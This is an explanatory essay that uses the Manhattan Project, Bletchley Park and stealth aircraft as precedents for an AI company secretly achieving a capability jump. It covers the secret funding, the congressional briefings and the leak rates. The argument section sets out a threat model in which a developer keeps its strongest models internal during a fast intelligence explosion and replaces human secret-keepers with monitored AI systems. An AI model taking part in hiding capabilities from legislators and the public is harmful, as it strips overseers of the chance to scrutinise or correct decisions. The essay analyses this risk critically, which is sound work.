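# Secret wartime technology programs as precedents for hidden jumps in AI capability

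## The three programs and the argument they are used to support

During the Second World War the United States built the atomic bomb, and Britain read much of Germany's most secret radio traffic. From the 1970s the United States developed aircraft that radar could barely detect. The two governments hid these decisive capabilities from most of their own legislators, some of their allies and the public. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite such programs as precedents. They worry that an AI company could achieve a capability jump (a large, fast gain in what a technology can do that gives its holder an advantage over others) and keep it secret. They reason that if a government could hide an industry the size of the Manhattan Project, a company could hide a better computer program.

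### What the programs built

The Manhattan Project was by far the largest of the three. In December 1938, German chemists discovered fission, in which neutrons split uranium nuclei and release energy. Within months, scientists in several countries understood that a chain of such splits might make an explosive. President Roosevelt set up a small uranium committee in October 1939, after Albert Einstein wrote to him about the danger of a German bomb, but it achieved little for three years. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates the serious commitment to September 1942, when Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge of the whole program. The program spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs.

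In June 1944, at the project's peak, its contractors employed a little over 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans. Conditions were bad and workers left quickly, so about 500,000 people worked on it in total. Few of them were scientists. Most of the labor and money went into building and running huge plants, which separated the rare explosive form of uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium at Hanford, Washington. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, calls the period that followed a "shortlived atomic monopoly", which ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

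Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, was the wartime home of Britain's codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, from 1939. Alastair Denniston ran the agency at first, and Edward Travis took over the work at Bletchley in 1942. The agency's best-known target was Enigma, a machine with rotating wheels that German forces used to encipher their radio messages. Polish mathematicians had broken the German army's Enigma in the early 1930s, and in July 1939, weeks before Germany invaded Poland, they showed British and French colleagues how. WTOP's *America 250* (2026), a company-sponsored series on American history, traces the Allies' early success to years of Polish and British work.

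Bletchley's staff used electromechanical machines called bombes to search for the settings of Enigma, which the Germans changed daily. In early 1944 they added Colossus, an electronic machine designed by the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers to help break the Lorenz cipher of the German high command. By then the staff was growing towards its peak of roughly 10,000. The British called the resulting intelligence Ultra, and it let Allied commanders read German orders and reports, sometimes within hours. Unlike the atomic bomb, Ultra gave the Allies a fragile advantage. Defense.info's *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age* points out that the Germans might have changed their machines or procedures if they had detected, or merely suspected, any codebreaking success.

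Stealth came a generation later, in 1974, when the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the US Air Force began a program to make aircraft that radar would detect only at short range. According to Westwick (2021), *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, the agencies wanted to cut the distance at which Soviet radars could pick up an aircraft by a factor of 10. An aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how much radar energy it reflects back, varies with the fourth power of that distance, so the engineers had to shrink the cross-section by a factor of 10,000. They did it mostly through the aircraft's shape and partly through materials that absorb radar waves.

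Technical managers in DARPA, the Air Force and the Pentagon's research office pushed the program forward, and two private firms, Lockheed and Northrop, competed for the work. Lockheed's small test aircraft, Have Blue, flew in 1977, and its production successor, the F-117, flew in 1981. Northrop won the contract for a stealth bomber, the B-2, that same year. The B-2 alone required thousands of new workers. The program's results became visible on 17 January 1991, when F-117s attacked Baghdad through a dense network of radar defenses. Iraq shot down no F-117s during the war.

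Stealth was a Cold War program, so it fits a little awkwardly with two programs from a world war. One reason to group them is that the earlier secrecy practices carried over. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) describes the Manhattan Project as the template for the secret programs of the Cold War, partly because it developed compartmentalization, the practice of giving each worker only the information needed for their own task. Collier's *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (2026) quotes Ben Rich, Lockheed's head of advanced projects, as saying that the F-117 was under "the tightest security lid since the atomic bomb."

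The better reason for including stealth is that the wartime programs leave open whether such secrets can be kept without a war. Censorship, patriotism and emergency budgets all helped to keep secrets in 1943, so a skeptic can fairly attribute those programs' success to the war. Lockheed and Northrop kept their stealth work secret in peacetime, with a working press and a Congress that had grown suspicious of the Pentagon. An AI company's position is closer to theirs, although both firms were working for a government that wanted the secret kept.

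### The argument

The argument about AI begins with a practice that is already ordinary. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. Every commercial model goes through such a phase, and the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, contains a guess that three to nine months usually pass between a new capability's first appearance inside a company and its announcement. The fear is that the gap will widen just when it matters most. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

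1. Governments have developed decisive technologies and hidden them for years from people with a strong claim to know.
2. An AI developer could do the same, by using its best models internally and releasing weaker ones or none.
3. Those models could do AI research and so produce better models, which would do the research faster still. Such a run of progress, called an intelligence explosion, might last only months.
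4. A dangerous advance could therefore take place, with a handful of people making the decisions about it, before anyone outside was able to respond.

People who take this seriously differ in how likely they think it is. The AI Futures Project expects that, by default, the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, would stay a closely guarded secret for some months. It also expects the leaders of the AGI project to try to extend that period while the system automated their research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates the scenario lower, as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning." Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) leaned towards the premise about internal use.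 Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected the models to stay internal and only a fifth expected public release. Twenty people is a small sample, and predicting that companies will hold a model back is a much weaker claim than predicting that nobody outside will find out about it.

A company might keep an AI advance secret for fear that rivals would race harder, that a foreign state would steal the model, or that a frightened public would press the government to shut the work down. The AI Futures Project also finds the fear of a shutdown in the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists obstacles to such secrecy: data centers large enough to see from space, investors who want to see growth, foreign spies,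 and employees who talk. It also suggests an answer to the problem of employees that has no historical counterpart. AI systems might replace many of the people who would otherwise have to keep the secret, and a company can monitor a machine's every output and erase its memory.

History directly supports the first step of this argument and gives some support, by analogy, to the claim that a company could do the same. It does not support the idea of an intelligence explosion, because atomic bombs did not help design later ones. The claim that AI will speed up its own development in this way needs evidence about AI.

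The precedents can settle only two questions, the first of which is how long secrecy holds. The conclusion requires the secret to last through the jump, so the faster the jump, the less time it has to stay secret. If an intelligence explosion took six months, six months of secrecy would be enough, and programs that stayed hidden for years would prove more than the argument requires, but if the same progress took ten years, hardly any precedent would be long enough.

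The other question is who makes decisions inside a secret program. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes secrecy as a "blessing in disguise" for Groves, who could make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics as long as the White House backed him. The AI Futures Project sees such concentrated decision-making as the main danger. It expects a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether the most advanced AI systems are trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which of their concerns to act on. A shorter secret is not necessarily safer, because three months may still cover the one decision that cannot be reversed, and a program hidden for a decade may have had competent critics inside it all along.

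### Secret from whom

Neither question has one answer per program, because a government keeps a secret from particular people and may succeed with some of them while it fails with others. Five audiences matter in these cases:

- **An enemy**, such as Germany for Bletchley Park.
- **An ally**, which may be a friend in the present war and a rival in the next. The Soviet Union was both to the builders of the bomb.
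- **The legislature**, which votes the money and can demand an account of it.
- **The public**, including the press and scientists outside the program.
- **The rest of the holder's own government**: ministers, officers and officials who have the rank to know but whom nobody has told.

The atomic bomb shows that these audiences can learn of a secret program years apart. In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD reported that a uranium bomb was feasible. A Soviet agent in London sent Moscow a summary that September. According to Ord, this was at about the same time as American scientists learned of the findings, and perhaps slightly earlier. Harry Truman, who would authorize the bomb's use, became vice president in January 1945. He learned what the bomb was only after Roosevelt's death in April made him president, three and a half years after the agent sent the summary.

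Writers on AI disagree about whether the Manhattan Project was a well-kept secret, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, treats the role of secrecy as contested. Ord stresses the project's failure to keep its secrets. He estimates that even a group with security as tight as that at Los Alamos would leak its key ideas within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough, so rivals would follow close behind. He concludes that AI developers cannot plan to build powerful systems first and then use their lead to work on safety, because they would have almost no lead.

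The AI Futures Project accepts the same failure but draws a different lesson from it, that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress even though it lost it to the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* goes further, claiming that the project's leaders put avoiding domestic political oversight ahead of preventing espionage. These readings are compatible once we specify whom the secret is being kept from. Soviet spying is strong evidence against the hope of keeping an AI breakthrough from a determined foreign state. It does little to reassure someone worried about secrecy from legislators, independent scientists and the public, and it may make that worry worse, because this kind of secrecy gives up scrutiny at home and provides little protection abroad.

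### Secrecy and lead

The duration of a program's secrecy is easy to confuse with the length of its lead. Secrecy lasts from the start of the program until a given audience learns of it. The lead is the time by which the holder of a capability is ahead of the next to get it. The Soviet government learned of the British findings in 1941 but had no bomb until 1949, because it still needed the uranium and factories to make one. The public learned of the bomb in August 1945, when the American lead had four years left.

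The American lead in stealth lasted more than a decade after official disclosure. Defense Secretary Harold Brown revealed the technology's existence in 1980, before the first F-117 had flown, and Iraq's defenses still could not cope with the aircraft in 1991. Westwick attributes much of this to manufacturing. Other countries struggled to shape the panels and handle the finicky coatings, and Kelly Johnson, the founder of Lockheed's secret workshop, had said of an earlier spy plane that the Soviets could not have copied it even from the blueprints. Much of the underlying theory came from a Soviet physicist's published work and had never been secret. According to Collier, the American research became a closely guarded secret only in 1977, so estimates of how long stealth stayed hidden depend on whether they count from that year or from 1974.

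Britain's lead from Ultra, by contrast, depended on secrecy, because Germany could have ended much of it almost overnight by changing its ciphers. Yet Britain kept hiding the achievement from its own public until the 1970s, long after Germany's surrender had ended the advantage that secrecy was meant to protect.

An AI capability jump could resemble either stealth or Ultra, depending on what a rival would need in order to catch up. A trained model is a set of computer files, so a thief could copy it without having to reproduce a factory. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that a state that stole a model able to automate AI research could quickly close the gap, provided it had enough computing power to run the model. This need for hardware makes the case more like the bomb and the B-2.

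## Paying for a secret program without telling the legislature

The hardware for the bomb cost about $2 billion, and the US Constitution bars the Treasury from paying out money that Congress has not appropriated by law. The leaders of the Manhattan Project therefore needed the votes of several hundred legislators, but wanted almost none of them to know what they were voting for.

### Money that Congress had already voted

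For the first four years, the problem of paying for the bomb without telling Congress hardly arose. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's technical account of the bomb, published days after Hiroshima, records that the first transfer was $6,000 from the Army and Navy for materials. An official reported it to the White House in February 1940. The uranium committee sat inside the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory that Congress had set up in 1901, so the laboratory's ordinary budget could cover the committee's modest needs. In October 1941 Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, to find out what a bomb would cost, and said he would find the money. This became much simpler two months later because the United States was at war, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding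 the Manhattan Project* (2018).

When the Army took over in 1942, it paid for the project from large accounts with broad purposes, including "Engineer Service, Army", which belonged to the Army Corps of Engineers, and "Expediting Production", a War Department fund. Congress had already voted the money, so the department could pass it to Groves as he needed it without a new vote or a new explanation. Groves later said that his plans had changed too quickly for a regular budget.

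Whether this was a misuse of the money is a matter of interpretation. Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who wrote about the bomb's funding in January 2024, describes officials siphoning money from pools that were technically meant for other things. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, treats the same transfers as routine allocations under a presidential directive. The budget headings were loose enough to support either view. The Corps of Engineers did build plants, but legislators who voted for its budget could not have guessed that it included the bomb project.

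Groves meant to keep Congress uninformed about the Manhattan Project. He applied compartmentalization to its members just as he did to workers, and held that nobody should have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position." He could maintain this rule only while existing accounts covered the project's costs. By early 1944, the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the fiscal year beginning that July, which would require a new appropriation. They consulted Roosevelt, who told them to brief the leaders of both parties in each house.

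### The briefings of 1944

On 18 February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, went with Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to the office of Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House. John McCormack, the Democratic majority leader, and Joseph Martin, the Republican minority leader, joined them. Stimson gave the project's history, its cost so far and an estimate of the total. Bush explained the science and how destructive the weapon was likely to be, and Marshall described its place in the strategy for winning the war. The three congressmen pledged their full support.

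They also agreed on a procedure, which Groves later described and Pry (2010) quotes at length in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*. The War Department would tell Rayburn in advance where in the bill it had placed the request, and Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee, which drafts spending bills, that they had discussed the subject with Stimson and Marshall and that nobody should question these items. Everyone else would hear only the most general reasons.

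In June, Stimson and Bush also briefed four senators: the majority leader, Alben Barkley; the minority leader, Wallace White; and the two senior members of the subcommittee on military appropriations, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. Pry places Marshall at both briefings, but the National Counterintelligence Center says that General George Richards, the War Department's budget officer, stood in for him at the second. Edmondson supports this version in Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, citing Stimson's diary, which records his disappointment that Marshall could not come. She also found that one senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going.

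Accounts differ on how many legislators knew. The introduction to the Statecraft interview puts the number at eight, and Edmondson herself says "seven or eight". Pry and the National Counterintelligence Center each name the same seven, three from the House and four from the Senate. Seven is the better figure for how many were briefed, although other members learned a good deal about the project but not its purpose.

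Congress then approved $800 million for the bomb under the heading "Expediting Production". The committee's hearing report explained the item with a paragraph about the importance of modern equipment for the armed forces. Edmondson read the floor debates in both houses and found that nobody had questioned it, though one senator objected to an unrelated provision. Edmondson could not establish whether the leaders had discouraged questions beforehand or whether the phrase was too dull to notice.

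Barton Bernstein, a historian at Stanford, complained that her article mostly reported what was long known, made errors and ignored decades of scholarship. *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, quotes his critique with approval. He has a good case that the story was not new, since Groves had described the House briefing in 1962. But the outline of her story agrees with the official history, and her search of the debates is useful evidence of how little the item stood out.

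### What Patterson told Stimson

The best evidence of what ordinary members of Congress knew is a four-page note that Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, sent Stimson on 25 February 1945 about his trouble with Congress. The War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) describes the "constant problem" of getting money from Congress while keeping the project secret.

Patterson's account suggests that the concealment was less complete than the story of the seven implies. He and Marshall had testified about the project off the record, in closed sessions of the House subcommittee on military appropriations. They had told its members, in general terms, that the project was the reason for the large sums requested under the headings Corps of Engineers and Expediting Production.

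Two weeks before he wrote the note, Patterson had gone with Richards to another House subcommittee, on deficiencies, which handled requests for extra money. Expediting Production was running short, and they wanted permission to move other War Department funds into it. They said the money was for the Manhattan District, the Army's name for the project, which they were working on at the president's direction. When asked about the cost, they said it had already cost $1.2 billion, but they declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee showed no sign of opposing the request.

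Members of Congress outside those closed meetings were hearing about the project from their constituents. Patterson saw no way to prevent this, because the project employed 120,000 people, had struggled to recruit them, and had "an air of mystery about it". Members passed on rumors of waste and expensive housing. Patterson reported that they were growing restless, partly because of the project's size and cost and partly because they could not find out officially what it was.

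These complaints show that by early 1945 a well-connected congressman could know that the project existed, where its main sites were and very roughly what it cost, but not what it was making. Patterson supervised the Expediting Production money himself, yet he told three congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project it was paying for. If he was telling the truth, compartmentalization had kept that information even from the second-ranking civilian in the War Department.

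### The members who would not let it drop

Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee that looked for waste in defense spending. In 1943 it became interested in the enormous construction site at Hanford and decided to visit Pasco, the nearest sizable town. The War Department refused to allow the visit, and Truman, with only Secretary of War Henry Stimson's word to go on, agreed to leave the matter until after the war. Late that year a *Washington Post* columnist nevertheless wrote that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and news agencies picked up the story before the government's censors had it withdrawn.

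Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee on military appropriations, was harder to put off. He was known for turning up at Army sites to look for wasteful spending. According to Thomas's memoir, as Edmondson recounts it, Engel paid for these trips himself and became suspicious of Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in. The War Department talked him out of a visit in late 1943. In February 1945 he wrote to Stimson, and John Taber, a fellow Republican on the Appropriations Committee, told Patterson that members of Congress were angry.

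On 24 February Patterson and Groves went to Taber's office to meet Engel, Taber and a third congressman, Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson offered them little except reassurance. He said that Bush and other eminent people backed the project, that some of the country's most capable companies were running it, and that public discussion would be dangerous. He also told Engel that it had been indiscreet to dictate his letter to a stenographer. Engel answered that he had a duty to ask what the War Department was doing with public money. He said he had "gone the limit" and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

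He had chosen his moment well, because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report that Wednesday, and any objection on the floor would be public. Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendly to the War Department, suggested showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended this to Stimson and also proposed that congressional leaders choose a few discreet members to visit the two main sites.

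Rayburn was away, so Stimson turned to Taber, and the two persuaded Engel not to object on the floor. In return, they promised him a visit to some of the project's "outside installations". Stimson and Groves went to Oak Ridge on 10 April to prepare for what the official history calls "future trouble with Congressmen". Roosevelt's death two days later delayed the tour, which Truman then had to approve.

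In May 1945 Groves and the district engineer spent two days showing five members of the House Appropriations Committee, including Engel and Taber, around Oak Ridge. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that the members came home satisfied that the money had been well spent and ready to support the next year's request. Groves claimed they were impressed enough to ask whether he needed more money, but Edmondson warns against taking everything he said at face value, and she found no record of what Engel thought. Senators had to wait until after Japan surrendered, when a group of them toured Hanford.

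The tour was a weak form of scrutiny. The two officers who most needed the congressmen's approval accompanied them around the site, and well over half the money had already been spent. Still, one stubborn subcommittee member had forced the War Department to open a site it had been determined to keep closed, even though he didn't know what the site was for.

### The strains on concealment

The size of the construction sites began to threaten the secret well before the budget did. At Oak Ridge, the government moved more than 1,000 people off their land. It paid them $34 an acre and gave them three weeks to leave, without telling them or the governor of Tennessee why. At Hanford, the Army's land purchases had already angered local people by the spring of 1943, when the contractor, Du Pont, began arranging housing for thousands of workers. Some of the land cases went to court, local newspapers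 ran critical stories, and rumors spread. Army officers visited service clubs in nearby towns to try to calm people down.

Truman's committee and Engel both took an interest in the project in 1943, months before anyone briefed Rayburn. The project was still drawing on existing accounts, so the budget had no special line for them to find. They were investigating its land, labor and construction. Officials hid the money from Congress well in 1944, but by then the project was already conspicuous to anyone who lived nearby.

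Roosevelt's officials had to tell congressional leaders about the project when it needed more money than Congress had already voted. Edmondson paraphrases their private attitude as "We need some money", with a grudging acceptance that Congress would have to hear about it. A company that pays for its research out of revenue or private investment doesn't have to ask a legislature for money, so it could avoid this particular disclosure.

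### Consent and oversight

Accounts disagree about Congress's role. Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* quotes a commentator, Kelly, who says that Congress was not told about the project, apart from "one or two key senators" who agreed to a blank check. Pry considers it a myth that Congress played no part. In his view, the seven leaders made the project possible and took responsibility for overseeing its money.

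Kelly's version is too simple. The leaders of both parties in both houses knew what they were funding, and members of at least two subcommittees knew they were funding something they were not allowed to ask about. The executive withheld the money's purpose from most of these people but did not deceive them about it. The remaining members were more nearly deceived. They voted for spending under a heading that was accurate but uninformative, and the explanation beside it was written to be overlooked. Many of them might have approved the money even if they had known its purpose. Pry repeats a story that Senator Millard Tydings told in 1947, in which Marshall asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars without saying why, and the committee asked whether a billion would be enough. Tydings was paraphrasing after the bomb had succeeded, so the story is better evidence of Marshall's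 prestige than of what anyone said.

Pry is right that the leaders' help was indispensable, but "overseeing" overstates what they did. To oversee a program, legislators need to be able to question it, check the answers and refuse the money. The seven could have refused the money, but they had little means of checking what they were told, since they had no staff to consult and no expertise of their own. Thomas wrote that he had never heard of fission before his briefing, and Rayburn said that he had never heard of Bush. Afterwards, the leaders helped mostly by keeping quiet, and their main task under the procedure they had agreed with Stimson was to stop colleagues from asking questions.

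Bush made the best defense of the arrangement in a 1949 book. He argued that a successful politician must be a good judge of whom to trust. Congress put billions into the bomb because its members trusted their leaders, and the leaders trusted Stimson. This is a reasonable account of how a legislature handles any subject that most of its members do not understand. It also shows how much the arrangement depended on Stimson's reputation. Trusting him could protect Congress against fraud, but it could do little to help Congress catch an honest mistake that he shared with his advisers. Engel, who did not rely on trust in any one person, came closer to doing an overseer's job, although he was looking for waste rather than a bomb.

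Rayburn later told a historian that he had once caught one of the seven members of the inner group looking guilty while talking to a reporter. He took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about the secret, and the reporter never did. Edmondson suspects that the story has been simplified. If it is roughly true, one of the seven leaked the secret within about a year and a half, and it stayed out of the press because the country was at war.

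Britain had a more candid way of hiding money. Every year Parliament approved a single sum for secret services, known as the Secret Vote, and did not ask how the government divided it. Bletchley Park came under the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, which lived on this money, while the armed forces paid the many servicewomen and men who worked there. Members of Parliament did not know about Ultra, but they did know that they were voting for secrets. Members of Congress who approved "Expediting Production" did not know even that. (After the war British ministers were less candid, and buried the cost of their own bomb.)

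### Stealth and the black budget

Kelly thinks that hiding such a large program from Congress would be impossible now, and Pry suggests that modern partisanship might prevent the necessary trust. Edmondson is less sure. She points out that sensitive briefings still go to small groups of senior members, who in her experience tend to keep quiet. The history of stealth aircraft supports her view, at least for the 1980s.

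By then hidden spending had become routine. The black budget is public money spent under headings that conceal its purpose. Tim Weiner, a journalist who wrote a book about it, traces it to the "Expediting Production" item of 1944. It grew enormously during the Cold War, and the Air Force's accounts became one of the main places to hide it. It funded work on the F-117 and the B-2. The Pentagon briefed selected members of the armed services and appropriations committees, while the rest of Congress voted on totals and code names.

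The code names used to hide spending could themselves attract attention. In the mid-1980s a large sum appeared in a Pentagon budget document under the name Aurora, and for years afterwards reporters speculated about a hypersonic spy plane. Ben Rich of Lockheed later wrote that Aurora was only a label for money connected with the competition to build the then-secret B-2 bomber.

Members complained about how much the system covered. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee from 1985, argued with Republican support that the Pentagon could declassify most of this spending without harming national security. The critics' suspicion was that secrecy protected programs from Congress as much as from the Soviet Union, and the B-2 gave them some support. In 1989, after years in which most members had no detailed figures, the Pentagon put the cost of the planned fleet of 132 bombers at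 about $70 billion. Opposition grew quickly, and the Air Force ended up with 21. The end of the Cold War would have shrunk the order in any case, so it is hard to say how much of the cut came from disclosure. (The Navy's A-12, another stealth aircraft, collapsed under its costs in 1991.)

Section 119 of title 10 of the United States Code, enacted in December 1987, requires the secretary of defense to report to Congress's defense committees each year on special access programs. These are classified programs with tighter limits on who may know of them than their secrecy level alone requires. The report must include the money requested for the programs, and a description, the main milestones and the costs of each major one. The Pentagon must also notify the committees of a new program at least 30 days before starting it.

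If the secretary decides that including some piece of information in the report would harm national security, the law lets him leave it out and give it only to the chairman and senior minority member of each defense committee. Counting the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses, that is roughly eight people, about as many as Stimson briefed in 1944. These members have a legal right to the information and get it every year, whereas Rayburn and his colleagues learned about the bomb because Roosevelt needed money and chose to tell them. But the other members of the committees, who also have to vote on the money, may still know nothing about the program.

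## Keeping workers, scientists and the press silent

A dull budget heading was enough to hide the bomb's funding from most of Congress, but it was harder to silence the people who worked on the bomb or who lived or reported near the work. Physicists themselves made the first attempt at secrecy in the spring of 1939, before any government had a bomb program.

### The physicists' own censorship

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had worried about publication for years. He patented his idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that scientists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that leading British physicists responded coolly, as they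 thought the chain reaction unworkable and secrecy alien to science.

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard tried again with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put the chance at 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real.

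In March, two groups at Columbia found that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, which a chain reaction requires. They sent papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, and then argued about whether to publish them. Fermi believed scientists had a moral duty to publish. But after a long discussion with Szilard and Edward Teller, he said that this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish, so he arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

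Szilard's friends drew up a plan in which scientists would still send papers to journals, to get credit for discovering something first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it although he doubted it could work.

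The secrecy pact could not work without Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which had just published its own discovery that fission releases neutrons. Szilard had written to him in February, but only to explain a cable that might follow. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later without mentioning secrecy, and no cable came for weeks. When the proposal arrived, the French refused it. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* blames a single American letter that had gone to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. Weart finds several motives. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would honor a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. They also feared losing credit, and with it the money for work on nuclear power. In addition, a science news service had wrongly reported that an American laboratory had announced their discovery first.

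On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, which began to support research. Columbia's physicists published too. George Pegram, the dean, made that decision partly because he believed Columbia's results had already spread to Illinois. But the physicist there had heard them from Szilard and had promised to keep them secret.

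A second attempt a year later went better. Szilard held back a paper on reactors, and a graduate student held back his doctoral thesis. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would work well in a reactor, but Pegram persuaded him not to publish it. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord gives a reason to doubt this: Soviet physicists published a correct finding about graphite, a form of carbon, in the *Physical Review* that same year, and the Germans apparently missed it.

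In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting the element later named plutonium. Szilard hinted at an official scheme for holding back such papers, although an admiral had told him weeks earlier that the physicists would have to organize any censorship themselves. On 15 June, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection published the first step towards making plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested.

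The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had proposed a censorship committee that spring. Journal editors agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee withheld the sensitive ones and promised to publish them eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, with no law behind it and eighteen months before the United States entered the war. The German conquest of France had changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. (The sudden gap in the journals became a clue for Soviet physicists.)

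### Compartmentalization and its price

Self-censorship worked for a few dozen physicists who knew one another, but the Army had to control tens of thousands of strangers. Under Groves, it compartmentalized almost everything. The National Counterintelligence Center describes regulations that sorted employees into small teams and forbade them to inspect or discuss other teams' work. The Army divided up plant blueprints so that nobody could work out the whole from one part. It had suppliers make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and told plant managers to split raw material orders among several firms. Officials gave workers at one Oak Ridge plant a plausible but false account of what they were making.

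Scientists at different sites needed permission to talk to one another. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, agreed on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange. They named the people who could exchange it and excluded information about production reactors, weapons and timetables. The physicist Henry Smyth, who headed two divisions, joked that he was not allowed to talk to himself, according to *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013).

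Groves claimed that telling people only what they needed to know for their own jobs improved both security and efficiency. A pipefitter who did not know what his plant made could not reveal it. Groves also believed that the rule kept scientists working on their own tasks instead of indulging their curiosity. Many of the scientists thought it made their work less efficient. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that he was being asked to do a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back." The rule had to be relaxed even at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer held regular meetings at which the scientific staff could discuss the whole weapon.

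Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. He said the facts showing that enough uranium-235 could be produced had been divided among separate compartments. His estimate can't be verified, and he had fought with Groves throughout the project. The clearest case of such a delay supports him, but it happened before the Army took over. In 1941 Lyman Briggs, who ran the uranium committee, filed away Britain's MAUD report without showing it to his scientists. Ord recounts that Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British program, discovered this only when he flew to America to ask why nobody had responded.

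James Franck, another physicist on the project, was more measured in September 1945. He conceded that the Army's officers had had to be unrelenting, but said the policy had wasted talent and lost precious time. He had disliked the rules, so he had little reason to exaggerate the need for them.

### How often people talked

The project's security officers recorded more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, according to their official history, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes. They also recorded about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage.

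Ord estimates that the whole project took about 220,000 person-years of work. Dividing the official counts by that figure gives roughly:

- 7 leak cases per 1,000 worker-years
- 0.5 suspected espionage cases per 1,000 worker-years
- 0.9 suspected sabotage cases per 1,000 worker-years

These rates are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The official history's count of leaks starts in September 1943, a year after Groves took charge, whereas Ord's estimate of person-years covers the whole project. If only half the person-years fell within the period of the count, the leak rate would double to about 14. It is also unclear when the count stopped. Aftergood (2014) says that officials wrote the internal history in 1944, but a *New York Times* story reproduced in Batvinis's *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) dates the Army's secret security report to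 December 1945. Ord took his estimate from an employment chart, and the accompanying peak figure of 125,000 omits several thousand military personnel.

The counts depend on what investigators noticed and chose to record. Some of the cases they pursued were trivial. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Investigators also missed serious cases. Aftergood points out that the officials who wrote the history wrongly believed that no substantial information had reached a foreign power.

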